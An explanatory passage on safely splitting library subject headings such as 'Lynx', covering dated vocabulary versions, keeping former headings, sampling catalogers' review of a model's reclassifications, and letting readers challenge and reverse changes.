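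Frequent changes cause problems even when each one is an improvement. Saved searches stop working, and libraries that update at different times have different headings for the same book. Relabeling used to take months, which gave libraries time to reconsider. Now that it is faster, they have to set that time aside deliberately, with a minimum comment period that also applies to urgent and politically ordered changes.

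### Splitting a heading safely

The list that proposes splitting "Lynx" would also rename "Lynx (Genus)", the heading for the whole group of species, as plain "Lynx". A record given "Lynx" before the change and one given it afterward would then have the same heading with different meanings, and a program that checked them against the current LCSH would accept both.

Dated versions of the vocabulary would solve this. If each record includes the version of LCSH its headings came from, the library can find every "Lynx" that predates the change. Recording the number of the official entry would also work, because the canceled heading is number 85079162 and the heading for the genus is number 95000565.

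Dates help only if they are correct. The draft entry for "Black History Month" has a note that the heading changed "in May 2025", although comments were open until March 2026. Another entry on the list still has "[month year]" where the date should go. The note should give the date the Library approved the change.

The library should also keep the former heading. The draft entries for the two species both list it as a cross-reference, but spell it "Lynxx", perhaps deliberately, because "Lynx" would now lead to the genus. Few readers will search for that spelling, but the cross-reference at least records where the new headings came from. Each book's record also needs its own copy of the old heading, hidden from readers if necessary.

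Next comes human review. Suppose a library has 600 books under the old "Lynx", and a model sorts them like this:

| Model's answer | Books | What catalogers check |
|---|---|---|
| Canada lynx | 280 | A random 100 |
| Eurasian lynx | 200 | A random 100 |
| Both species, or the whole genus | 70 | All |
| Unclear | 50 | All |

The catalogers look at 320 books instead of 600. They should decide on each heading before seeing the model's answer, so that it doesn't influence them. If they find no mistakes among the 100 books on the Canada lynx, the library can be about 95% confident that the error rate in that group is below 3% (roughly 3 divided by the number checked), or no more than about eight wrong headings among the 280.

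If a library finds several mistakes, it should look for a pattern before correcting them one at a time. For example, the Iberian lynx has its own heading, "Lynx pardinus", but a model without that option might have filed books about the species under "Eurasian lynx". The library could add the option and rerun the model on the whole group.

Finally, people need a way to challenge a result, and the library needs a way to reverse it. An author who notices the wrong species should be able to report it from the record's page. Someone who didn't order the change should review the complaint and have the authority to undo the change. Michael McDonald in practice lacked that authority when he objected to the grant cancellations. If the split proves to be a mistake, the library can restore the old headings it saved. Books cataloged since the change have no saved heading, but a program can assign them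 "Lynx", because that heading covered both species.

The same steps would work for "Juvenile delinquents", with a stricter standard. A 3% error rate is tolerable for lynxes, since at worst a reader misses a book. If a model puts "Juvenile prisoners" on the memoir of someone who got into trouble at fifteen but never went to prison, the catalog will contain a false statement about a real person, and other libraries will copy it. Catalogers should check every memoir and biography in the file, however well the model does on the sample.
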